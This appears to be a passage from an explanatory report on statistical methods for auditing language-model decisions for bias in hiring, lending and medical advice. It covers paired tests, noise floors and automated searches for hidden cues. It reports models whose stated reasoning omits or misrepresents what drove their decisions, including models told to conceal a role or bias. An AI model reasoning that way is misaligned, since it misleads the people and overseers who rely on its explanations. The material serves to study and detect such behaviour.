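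Yang and colleagues then reanalysed the MedPerturb data, which Gourabathina and colleagues had presented as evidence that models are more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style. Of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases, 5 were significant, all from the smaller model and "colorful" rewrites, which added exclamations and words like "really". In a separate analysis, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Repeating identical texts measures only random variation, so it is not a sufficient baseline when the edit rewrites many words.

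The reanalysis doesn't show that the other effects are absent. It used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase may itself alter the meaning, which would mean the cue has to produce a larger change to be detected.

### Average effect, flip rate and noise floor

Suppose a lender tests formal wording on 1,000 loan applications. Let *a* be the number that the model approves only in the formal version, and *b* the number that it approves only in the casual version. For *n* pairs:

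average effect = (*a* − *b*) / *n*

flip rate = (*a* + *b*) / *n*

The average effect equals the approval rate with the cue minus the rate without it, because applications that get the same decision twice cancel out. To estimate the noise floor, the tester runs the same text *R* times. If the model approves it *k* times:

noise floor for one case = *k*(*R* − *k*) / [*R*(*R* − 1) / 2]

The noise floor for a case is the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. If the model approves a case in eight of ten runs, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, or about 36 per cent. The overall noise floor is the average over cases.

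The table shows three invented results for the lender.

| | Approved only with cue (*a*) | Approved only without cue (*b*) | Average effect | Flip rate | Noise floor | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips mostly in one direction | 45 | 15 | 3 points | 6% | 2.5% | 15 |
| Flips equally in both directions | 30 | 30 | 0 points | 6% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Every application borderline | 300 | 200 | 10 points | 50% | 49% | 20 |

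McNemar's test shows whether the average effect could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs with different decisions. If the cue makes no difference, each of these is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. In the first row, the coin has landed heads 45 times and tails 15 times. The test statistic is

(*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*) = 30² / 60 = 15

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001. If the cue had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 10,000 tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points.

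This formula is an approximation, and with few flips the choice of test version can affect the result. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The "exact" version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, was so conservative that it often missed real effects. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In one medical study with 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p version gives 0.035, so only the mid-p result is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

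In the second row, the average effect and the test statistic are both zero, so an audit that reported only these would show no effect. But the model changed its decision on 60 applications. With a noise floor of 2.5 per cent, identical texts would have produced about 25 changes, so the edit accounts for roughly 35 of the 60. It helped about as many applicants as it harmed. Comparing the edit with a matched paraphrase would show whether formality caused the extra changes or any rewording would have.

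The first row has the same 35 extra changes, but most favour formal applicants. The lender needs a different remedy for each result, because the first row shows a preference for formal wording and the other shows general instability.

The third row shows the opposite danger, an effect that the flip rate hides. Suppose the model approves each casual application with a probability of 50 per cent and each formal one with 60 per cent. The casual text has a noise floor of 50 per cent and the formal text one of 48, an average of 49. The flip rate between the versions is 50 per cent, hardly more than chance, yet formality gains 100 applicants a loan. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the general rule for a single case:

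expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (change in approval probability)²

A shift of 10 points adds only 1 point to the flip rate because the change is squared, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence that the cue has no effect. McNemar's test detects the shift easily because it uses the direction of the changes.

Noise floors vary too much to reuse one from another study. Bellibatlu and colleagues' figure of 8.7 per cent is an average over six kinds of decision. The noise floor was 2.2 per cent for sending patients to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the averages ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest averages.

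The floor also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer gave the same decisions every time. For a model running on a provider's servers, repeated decisions still differed 2.3 per cent of the time. Testing at zero can also exaggerate a cue's effect if the deployed system uses a higher temperature. A cue that moves the probability of approval from 49 to 51 per cent would reverse the decision every time at zero, but would raise the approval rate only slightly at a higher temperature.

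A measured average can also change between runs when no cue is added. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes sending every unaltered prompt a second time. The models' rates of choosing an option changed by 1.1 to 2.5 points, while adding a sentence meant to influence the choice changed those rates 5 to 14 times as much.

Some models report the probability of each possible answer, which reveals shifts too small to change a decision. Yang and colleagues asked one such model whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject's gender changed the answer only 0.7 points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the subject female consistently lowered the odds of "professor". Many commercial models don't report these probabilities, but a tester can estimate them by running each version many times.

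### Positive controls

A model might show no effect of tone because it ignores the whole text. Priest ruled this out by adding a documented bank error and a financial loss to 200 complaints, and by rewriting the same complaints so that the problem was the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of awarding money was 91.5 percentage points higher for the strengthened complaints than for the weakened ones. Across the three systems he tested, the effect of changing the facts was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest difference between social styles.

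Yang and colleagues used a control with an even more obvious expected effect. They changed the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male, and the answers changed 87 and 96 per cent of the time. As a negative control, a change that should have no effect, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. Four of their five measures showed no significant change.

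A test that detects a shift of 90 points in controls this strong may still miss a shift of 3 points if it uses too few pairs. With a flip rate of 6 per cent, a tester needs roughly 520 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points, and roughly 4,700 for an effect of 1 point.

### Testing many cues, and showing that an effect is small

With the usual threshold of 0.05, a cue that has no effect still has up to a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant result. A tester who tries twenty such cues has up to a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twenty cues would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The first result in the table, with a p-value of about 0.0001, would still be significant after correction even if the lender had tested 400 cues.

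Arcuschin and colleagues use this correction because their method generates and tests many cues automatically. They count every cue that enters testing, including those they later drop, because the correction would not work if they counted only the cues that looked promising.

The Bonferroni correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Priest used for his comparisons between styles, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the tester reports. For twenty cues and a limit of 5 per cent, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on up to 0.05. The tester then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

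An equivalence test can show that an effect is small, whereas a non-significant result may only mean that the test had too few pairs. The tester first decides how large an average effect would be acceptable, say 1 point in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out an average effect above +1 and one below −1. In practice, the tester checks whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between those limits.

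The second row of the table shows a measured average effect of exactly zero, but it fails this test with a limit of 1 point because the interval, based on 1,000 pairs and 60 flips, runs from −1.3 to +1.3 points. It would pass with a limit of 2 points. Even if formality truly had no average effect, the lender would need about 5,100 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of passing with a limit of 1 point.

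In Priest's test on new complaints, every difference in payment rate between social styles was within his limit of 1 percentage point. When he added 2,000 earlier complaints, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low social status was 0.84 points, but the interval reached 1.11, so he could no longer rule out a gap above 1 point. He had chosen the limit after seeing his main results, so he treats it only as a benchmark of size. A tester who sets the limit beforehand has a stronger claim, but still has to argue that 1 point is acceptable. For a lender with a million applicants, a 1-point gap could change 10,000 decisions if everyone wrote in one style instead of the other.

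For the stability of individual decisions, the tester needs a separate limit on how far the flip rate may exceed the rate for paraphrases.

### How a careful test can still mislead

A test with too few base cases can't reliably show whether a cue affects a model's decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues began with four patient descriptions and six decisions about each. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions, but resubmitting the original description changed 5, so the 6 changes are weak evidence of an effect. With one run of each version, even if the decisions for all four patients had changed in the same direction, the p-value would still have been 0.125.

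Repeating the same cases doesn't make up for having too few, since ten runs of sixteen cases still test only sixteen cases. In a later run, four cases gave a noise floor of 13.6 per cent, while sixteen gave 8.7 per cent. To expect 25 chance flips, a tester would need 184 pairs at the first rate and 289 at the second.

A statistically significant result may also fail to carry over to other cases, prompts or ways of scoring the answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, used three language models to label whether medical advice told the patient to seek care. In one model's labels, advice to patients who wrote with little detail recommended a visit more often than advice to patients who wrote carefully. Another model's labels for the same advice showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. Agreement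 among the three models averaged 0.118 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Liu and colleagues recommend using several evaluators. If the deployed system asks the model for a plain yes or no, the test can do the same, which avoids the problem. The tester should also set aside some cases to confirm the result, as Priest did, and repeat the test with differently worded instructions. McNemar's test allows for chance differences between cases, but it can't show how a different prompt would have changed the result.

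A test case's format may be unlike anything the deployed system receives. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles are more structured than real résumés, and that when asked for the probability of being hired, the model may give an estimate that partly reflects whether the freelancer would accept the job. Bellibatlu and colleagues state a patient's limited English in a single line, whereas a real record would reveal it through the person's name or the way a clinician wrote the notes. A model could be unaffected by the line and still respond to those signs. The model may also detect that an obviously artificial case is a test. Important results are therefore worth repeating on real files in the deployed system's format, with only the cue changed.

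## Searching for cues that nobody has listed

A counterfactual pair can only test a cue that someone has thought of. Earlier researchers had changed the names on a set of résumés to test language models for racial and gender bias, and found both, but they did not test for fluency in Spanish. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same résumés but had a language model list the cues to test, which led them to find that a line about fluent Spanish also shifted one model's decisions.

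Their method needs only the tested model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. They applied it to 1,336 résumés for a software job at Meta, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3.

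### From a pile of applications to a list of biases

The method has six steps.

1. An embedding model turns each file into a list of numbers, so that similar files get similar numbers. A clustering program sorts the files into ten groups and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 files and proposes concepts that might sway "a malicious or biased human". For each concept it describes one edit that strengthens the cue and one that weakens it. It never sees the tested model's decisions.
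3. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, makes both edits to each file.
4. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per concept from 1 to 5 for how cleanly they isolate the cue. A concept survives if at least three-quarters of its pairs score 4 or 5.
5. The tested model judges a sample of the original files. If its reasoning cites a concept as a reason in more than 30 per cent of them, the researchers drop that concept.
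6. The tested model judges the edited pairs in stages, starting with 200 files and doubling the number each time.

For the hiring task, o3 proposed 260 concepts. Three were duplicates and 167 failed the check in step 4, which left 90. The researchers excluded 65 of these because Claude Sonnet 4 cited them too often, 19 in its ordinary reasoning and 46 when its decisions changed. They excluded another 19 that had no significant effect and reported the remaining six.

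Testing in stages saves money, but checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm. The researchers therefore demand much stronger evidence early on. If *t* is the fraction of files used so far, a concept passes when its p-value in McNemar's test is below

threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is set so that the threshold at *t* = 1 equals the Bonferroni-corrected one. Gemma 3 27B had 80 concepts left to test in hiring, so its final threshold was 0.05 / 80 = 0.000625 and *z* was 3.42. Halfway through the files, the threshold was about 0.0000013. The researchers also abandon a concept once its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1 per cent.

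The experiments took 3.9 million requests in total and cost about $5,000, or $97 per reported bias. Without early stopping, they would have cost roughly $7,500.

### The definition of an unverbalized bias

An *unverbalized bias* is a cue that shifts decisions although the model's written reasoning rarely cites it as a reason. Let *a* and *b* again count the cases approved only with the cue and only without it, and let *c* be the number of these changed decisions in which the reasoning for either version cites the cue. The cue is an unverbalized bias if

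1. *a* and *b* differ significantly in McNemar's test, after correction for the number of concepts, and
2. *c* / (*a* + *b*) ≤ 0.30.

If 60 decisions changed, the reasoning could cite the cue in at most 18 of them. Dismissing the cue as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but just repeating a fact from the application does not.

Choosing a threshold other than 30 per cent would have had little effect, because most concepts were cited either nearly always or hardly ever. Only 11 per cent of the combinations of concept and model had citation rates between 20 and 40 per cent in ordinary reasoning. The labelling of citations is less certain. GPT-5-mini did the labelling and agreed with two human annotators in 84 of 100 sample cases. It tended to label concepts as cited when the humans did not, which would remove some real biases from the results.

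The first condition also misses any cue that helps as many applicants as it harms, because *a* and *b* are then equal.

### What the search found

The researchers reported 52 unverbalized biases.

| Type of cue | Hiring | Loans | Admissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| Race, ethnicity or religion | 11 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Language or tone | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The average effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with a mean of 3.4. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they did not test this.

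The 52 findings represent fewer than 52 separate biases, because the table counts every version of an attribute that passed. The proposing model often described one attribute in several ways, for instance by changing pronouns or a first name, or by writing "male Director". Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring appears four times. The six findings on language and tone cover three cues: Spanish ability, English proficiency and formal tone.

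46 of the 52 findings concern attributes that a protected-attribute audit would probably have included. This does not show that incidental attributes matter less, because the instructions to o3 listed both protected attributes and "incidental metadata" as examples of what to look for, and the later filters removed many other cues.

The researchers then took the three new cues to the tasks in which they had not found them.

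| Cue | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | +4.0 points, rarely cited | −0.5, not significant | +4.8, not significant |
| English proficiency | +21.5, cited in 79% of responses | +2.1 to +4.8, rarely cited | Cited too often to test |
| Formal tone | −1.3, not significant | +3.3 to +4.4, rarely cited | Cited too often to test |

None of the three was an unverbalized bias in a second task, but they may still influence decisions in more than one. The estimated effect of Spanish is larger in admissions than in hiring, where it was first found, and the admissions result probably missed significance because the test was too small. English proficiency had a far larger effect in hiring than in loans, but it didn't count as unverbalized in hiring because the models openly cited it. The loan test for Spanish also used Gemma 3 12B, while the original finding came from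 QwQ-32B.

The suggestion that the Spanish effect is partly ethnic rests on an experiment with similar limits. The researchers added fluency in one of four languages to 200 résumés and tested four models, but not QwQ-32B. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French changed them by −0.5 to 2.0, and German by −2.5 to 1.0. Mandarin raised them by 5.5 points in one model and by 0 to 2.5 in the others. None of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

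In the full results, 17 of the 52 findings have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero. GPT-4.1's preference for women in lending, for instance, was 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. The intervals come from a formula for two independent groups, even though both versions describe the same applicant, so they are wider than a paired comparison would give. McNemar's test uses the pairing and is the better guide here.

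The reported effect sizes may well be too high, because a weak effect is more likely to pass a strict threshold when chance has exaggerated it. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because their strict thresholds suppress borderline findings, but that suppression makes the number of findings too low, not the sizes.

### What the search misses

To test whether the method can find biases that a model conceals, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans according to a certain attribute and never to mention it. They did this for 20 attributes in both directions. The method found 34 of the 40 biases, or 85 per cent, and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because the citation detector wrongly flagged ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the attribute.

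The conditions of this test were favourable. The instructions were "always approve" and "always reject", while the natural biases changed only a few percent of decisions. The attributes also came from the list the method had already generated, so the check could not measure how often o3 fails to think of a cue.

That failure may be common. o3 read only 30 files per task, and a random sample of that size would have a 74 per cent chance of missing a cue found in 1 per cent of files. The order of the candidates and the date in the system prompt are not in the files. A search for what might sway a biased human could also easily miss a quirk that only a machine would have. A tester can add cues to the list by hand, and should at least add every data field that the deployed system receives.

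Other cues are on the list but are never tested. o3 proposed résumé length three times, and it failed the check for confounds each time. The model that shortened the résumés had also deleted achievements and, in a few cases, whole jobs, so a preference for the longer versions could have been a reasonable preference for better-documented candidates. The researchers were right to reject these pairs, but this left the effect of length untested. They rejected school prestige for a similar reason, because the edit often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a shorter degree from a community college.

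A cue may still have an effect even if its test result is not significant. Arcuschin and colleagues reran nine hiring concepts on Gemma 3 12B, three times each, with freshly written résumés and without the filters or early stopping. The five concepts that had not been significant in earlier runs moved the model's decisions by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the four that had been. One of the five, a professional-looking email domain, raised the interview rate by 1.2 to 2.7 points. This is the closest thing to a published test of an applicant's email address, although the paper does not give the exact edit.

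One run is therefore not enough. In five runs on the loan data with Gemma 3 12B, the method found a gender bias every time, biases related to English proficiency and formal tone four times, and an ethnicity bias twice. No two runs found opposite biases.

### Cited reasons can be improper too

The method searches for hidden influences, so it discards the ones that a model mentions in its reasoning. The discarded influences were often larger than the hidden ones. A sentence about taking online courses raised a candidate's interview rate by 18 points, and an address in the employer's city, rather than in a distant country, raised it by 20. The researchers dropped both because they always appeared in the reasoning. An employer might defend either preference, but someone has to decide whether to, and anyone who read only the list of 52 would not know that the decision was needed.

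Without Grok, six models and 321 concepts gave 1,926 combinations. In 81 per cent of them, the researchers dropped the concept because the model cited it. In more than half of these cases, the citations were in the reasoning about the original files, so the researchers did not measure the effect. A tester who wants a full list of improper influences should run the paired test on every concept and record the citation rate beside the effect, without using that rate to drop concepts.

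The filtered list can mislead when used to compare models. Grok 4.1 Fast had only three unverbalized biases, none of them in admissions, but it mentioned race and gender far more than the other models did. It brought up one race-related concept in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary admissions decisions, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. For example, it wrote that an applicant called Shanice was "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and that this "adds diversity value". Of 30 concepts that were unverbalized biases in other models, 17 showed no significant effect in Grok, and the researchers dropped ten because Grok mentioned them. The results do not show whether Grok relied on those ten more or less than the other models did.

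In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Under the definition, this counts as verbalizing the attribute. But if a model's approvals shift with ethnicity while it writes that ethnicity is irrelevant, its reasoning is more misleading than if it hadn't mentioned ethnicity at all.

### What stated reasoning can reveal

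Reading a model's reasoning takes much less work than running thousands of pairs, but two faults could limit how far a tester can trust the reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *incomplete* explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from *unsound* ones, which cite something that did not.

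Models often leave an influence out of their stated reasoning, even when it is obvious. Luo and colleagues gave two 2026 models factual multiple-choice questions with a remark that the user liked one of the options. Where this remark switched the answer, Qwen3.5-9B named it as a reason 22.5 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 12B 12 per cent, after adjustment for switches due to chance. When the prompt included an instruction to ignore the user's opinion, the rates fell to 2 and 0 per cent. So an instruction to ignore a cue may remove it from the reasoning without removing its influence.

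Both models are small, and the cue was a remark about a quiz question, not a detail in a job application. But larger models can hide an influence too. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo respond to political statements as a "radical Republican", which raised its rate of agreement by 32 points. Its reasoning mentioned the role in 48 per cent of the changed answers. When they also told it to conceal the role, the mentions stopped and the effect was 39 points.

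Training a model to reason at length did not solve the problem either. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ-32B has had this training. Each showed three unverbalized biases on the loan task, though not the same three. Only QwQ-32B favoured women, and only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct favoured formal writing.

A written reason may also have little to do with the decision that follows it. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), a model guesses which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant, whose honesty the model cannot check, reports the colour of a second chip. The experiment varies only the description of this participant. The model rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means ignoring the report, and justifies the rating in two or three sentences.

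The most common justification was that the model had no track record for the participant. After writing this, Claude Sonnet 5 ignored the report in 13 to 35 per cent of sessions and used it in the rest. Across the study, the same justification could accompany any rating from 0.5 to 1.0.

Searching the justifications for sensitive words would not have worked either. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its high reasoning setting, ignored 67 per cent of reports from an "Indigenous" participant, but only 3 per cent of its justifications for doing so mentioned identity, compared with 65 per cent when the word was "Black". In Spanish, the models' justifications for ignoring a participant mentioned identity in 70 per cent of cases when the word was "afrodescendiente" and in none when it was "negro". The models also ignored reports more often when the participant was described as left-handed, tall or late than when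 there was no description.

A model's stated reasoning reveals more when a tester compares it across a counterfactual pair. Claude Sonnet 4 received a loan application from a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the applicant was Caucasian, it called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", flagged possible fraud and rejected the loan. When he was African American, it called the same income "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Either explanation looks reasonable by itself, but comparing them shows that the model treated the same income differently. Its reasoning mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7 per cent of the decisions that changed.

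A tester who has no cue in mind can also use the model's reasoning. Luo and colleagues ask a model for a decision and an explanation, have a second model delete every detail not given as a reason in the explanation, and then submit the shortened case to replace the first decision with a cleaner one. The same method can help find cues. If the decision changes at a rate above the noise floor, a deleted detail probably mattered, and the tester can look for it by restoring the deleted details one at a time. The shorter text could itself cause some changes, so any cue found this way still needs a paired test.

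### Starting from the model's choices

Another way to find cues that nobody would think of is to look for patterns in a model's past choices. Most of this work is on reward models and *model judges*, which are language models that pick the better of two answers. Both assess texts rather than people, but the methods could be applied to job applications.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected 27,734 pairs of answers and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose one answer from each pair. They converted each answer into numbers with an embedding model and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with a few active features at a time, then learned 32 features from these differences. GPT-5.1 read the five most extreme pairs for each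 feature and described how the answers differed. A second model checked each description on 100 new pairs, and 18 of the 32 passed.

All three judges preferred answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while the human raters tended to prefer flexibility and uncertainty. On questions about academic life, the search found that GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal answers than Reddit users did, without anyone having to suspect formality in advance.

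But the readable features explain only part of the judges' behaviour. They predicted the choices with a score of 61 to 66, where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. A network trained directly on the choices scored 81 to 84, but at most 6 of its 32 features had a description that passed the check. The features are also only correlated with the choices. If formal answers tend to be more accurate, a judge that selects for accuracy will also appear to select for formality. Such features are therefore candidates for a paired test.

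In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) use a judge's mistakes to find its biases. They start with seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and have a larger model rewrite wrong answers to exploit them. When the judge picks a wrong answer, they ask it to explain its choice, and then to explain its explanation. The larger model reads the explanations, names any new bias it detects and adds it to the list for the next round. This produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small judges. One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

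These counts are too generous because Lai and colleagues accept a bias whenever the judge makes more errors on the rewritten answers than on the originals, however small the difference. A cue with no effect would pass about half the time by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues use a much stricter test, which would miss many real effects of the size that Lai and colleagues accept.

Searches on reward models have found stranger preferences. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds, which worked better than proposing many at once and keeping the best. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing, a cue unlikely to appear on a list of what might sway a biased human. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and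 colleagues (2026) examined five reward models and found preferences for the styles of particular language models and for the order of the answers.

A few examples can be enough if each candidate cue is tested. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, filtered the explanations with counterfactual edits and found six likely biases.

Researchers can look for candidate cues in training data before there is a model to test. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a set of human preferences between answers, without a list of suspected cues, and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted which answer people had preferred. For factual questions, the predictive feature was the use of headings. A model trained on such data could learn these shortcuts, but whether it has done so must be tested separately.

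An employer or lender could combine these approaches by first collecting a few thousand of the system's past decisions and looking for features of the text that predict approval among applicants with similar qualifications. This search can find cues that nobody thought of. The employer or lender would then add each feature to new files or remove it, and count how many decisions change, to rule out features that merely accompany good applications.

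### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) may find an influence there that doesn't show in the model's decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three open models with two to nine billion parameters. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences typical of a beginner, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents expertise. The further a new text's activations lie along this direction, the more strongly the model represents the user as an expert.

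The researchers then asked work-related questions and added a phrase about the user's gender, race or income. These phrases often changed the expertise score, while the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender. The score measures something that can affect a decision. In a hiring task, shifting the smallest model's activations along the expertise direction raised its hiring rate from 50 to 75 per cent, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 25 per cent.

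A difference in the score does not show that a decision is biased, because the model may not use that difference when it decides. For the two smaller models, the differences also tended to shrink once the prompt stated a relevant occupation, as any real application would. Fuentes and Mueller chose their attributes in advance, so their experiment did not search for unknown cues. But the score is continuous, so it can register shifts too small to change a yes-or-no decision. A tester could use it to screen hundreds of machine-proposed cues on a few files each, then run the full paired test only on the cues that change the score most.

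## What happens when writing style or a name changes

### How patients write

A model should give the same advice to two patients with the same symptoms, even if one of them types in capitals. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They took about 200 patient messages from two collections. One contains cancer patients' questions with case summaries written by GPT-4, and the other contains posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They left out conditions for which gender matters medically.

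Each message had nine altered versions. Llama-3-8B wrote four, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound unsure, or added "colorful" language. A program made the other five, which used lower case, capitals, typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks. The models answered every version three times. Llama-3-8B then labeled whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

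The table shows the changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted. Each figure is averaged over the four models and both collections.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
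| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only messages for which the researchers had a clinician's verdict, so it can be higher than the column before it.

All nine edits changed this advice more often than resubmission did, by roughly 7 to 9 points on average, according to the paper. Advice about visits and tests changed by only about 3 points. More worryingly, the edits led the models to tell an average of about 4 more patients in every 100 to stay at home when a clinician would have given them more care.

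Colourful language changed the most advice, but in no clear direction. If the columns share a denominator, as the paper's definitions suggest, 6.5 of the 12.9 points were changes towards managing at home and 6.4 were changes away from it. Lower case changed less than half as much advice, but almost always towards managing at home, so it caused nearly as many errors as colourful language. Typos mostly shifted the advice towards more care.

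The colourful messages were also 10 to 15 per cent longer than the originals, and the researchers did not compare them with matched paraphrases, so some of the changes may come from rewording alone. This objection is weaker for lower case, capitals and extra spaces, which keep the same words but change the tokens the model receives.

A style edit can also affect one group more than another. After the program added extra spaces, the models made about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men. An audit that changed only the patient's gender in neatly typed messages would have missed this difference.

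In another experiment, AI agents played patients from about 1,300 exam-style cases, and the models had to diagnose them. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points with every type of edit, whether the models read a written case or held a conversation. The drop was about as large for exclamation marks as for typos. Because the drops were so similar, something common to all the edited runs may have caused part of them.

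GPT-4 and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to a model that a clinic would buy in late 2026. Later work on triage doesn't directly update the figures, because Yang and colleagues reanalysed data from the old models, and Aljohani and colleagues added a line of context instead of changing how the patient wrote. Style still affects some newer models in other tasks. For example, formal wording affected loan approvals by models from 2025.

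### Models compared with medical students

A model's sensitivity to style would matter less if clinicians were just as sensitive. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina and colleagues put the same three questions about care to 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, and to four models from the same families as before. Three students read each of 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

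The paper concludes that gender and style affect the models more than they affect the students. Its evidence is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to the original message reduces uncertainty about the answer to the altered one. A higher figure is supposed to mean steadier decisions.

But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a student recommends managing at home in half of all cases and changes 20 per cent of all their answers after an edit, equally in both directions. The mutual information is 0.28 bits. A model that recommends managing at home in 2 cases out of 100 and never changes an answer gets only 0.14 bits, because its answers hardly vary. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home, so their low figures do not show that they were less steady than the students.

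The researchers also had two AI agents turn a written case into a conversation between doctor and patient, then had GPT-4 summarize the patient's answers. Students who read the summary recommended managing at home over 30 per cent more often than students who read the original, and recommended tests and other resources 20 per cent less often. The change had little effect on the models' average recommendations.

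This isn't necessarily a bias, because the conversation may have left out medical details. If it did, the students were right to answer differently, and the models may have missed a real change. A clinic that gives its staff AI summaries should check them against the original cases before it blames the staff or the model for a changed decision.

### What a user's earlier messages reveal

People also reveal something about themselves when they chat with a model about other subjects. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same new questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They gave these conversations to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B and compared the models' answers across gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. The participants had reported these characteristics, but the models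 were not given that information.

| Question | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| What salary should I ask for? | Lower for non-White than White users, and for older users; Llama 3 suggested more to women than to men |
| Should I seek medical help? | "Yes" more often for most non-White groups; less often for older users and, from Qwen3, for non-binary users |
| Do I have this legal right? | Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more favourable answers than men; Qwen3 favoured Black over White users |
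| Am I eligible for this benefit? | Both models told women and non-binary users "yes" less often than men |
| Is this politically charged claim true? | More liberal answers for women, non-binary and Hispanic users; more conservative ones for Black and older users |

In some of these applications, the answers to over half the questions differed significantly between groups, but with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400 a year. For the yes-or-no questions, the charts of gender and ethnicity extend to about 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a 50 per cent chance of "yes" by about 2.5 points. The researchers picked the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about, where a small influence is most likely to show.

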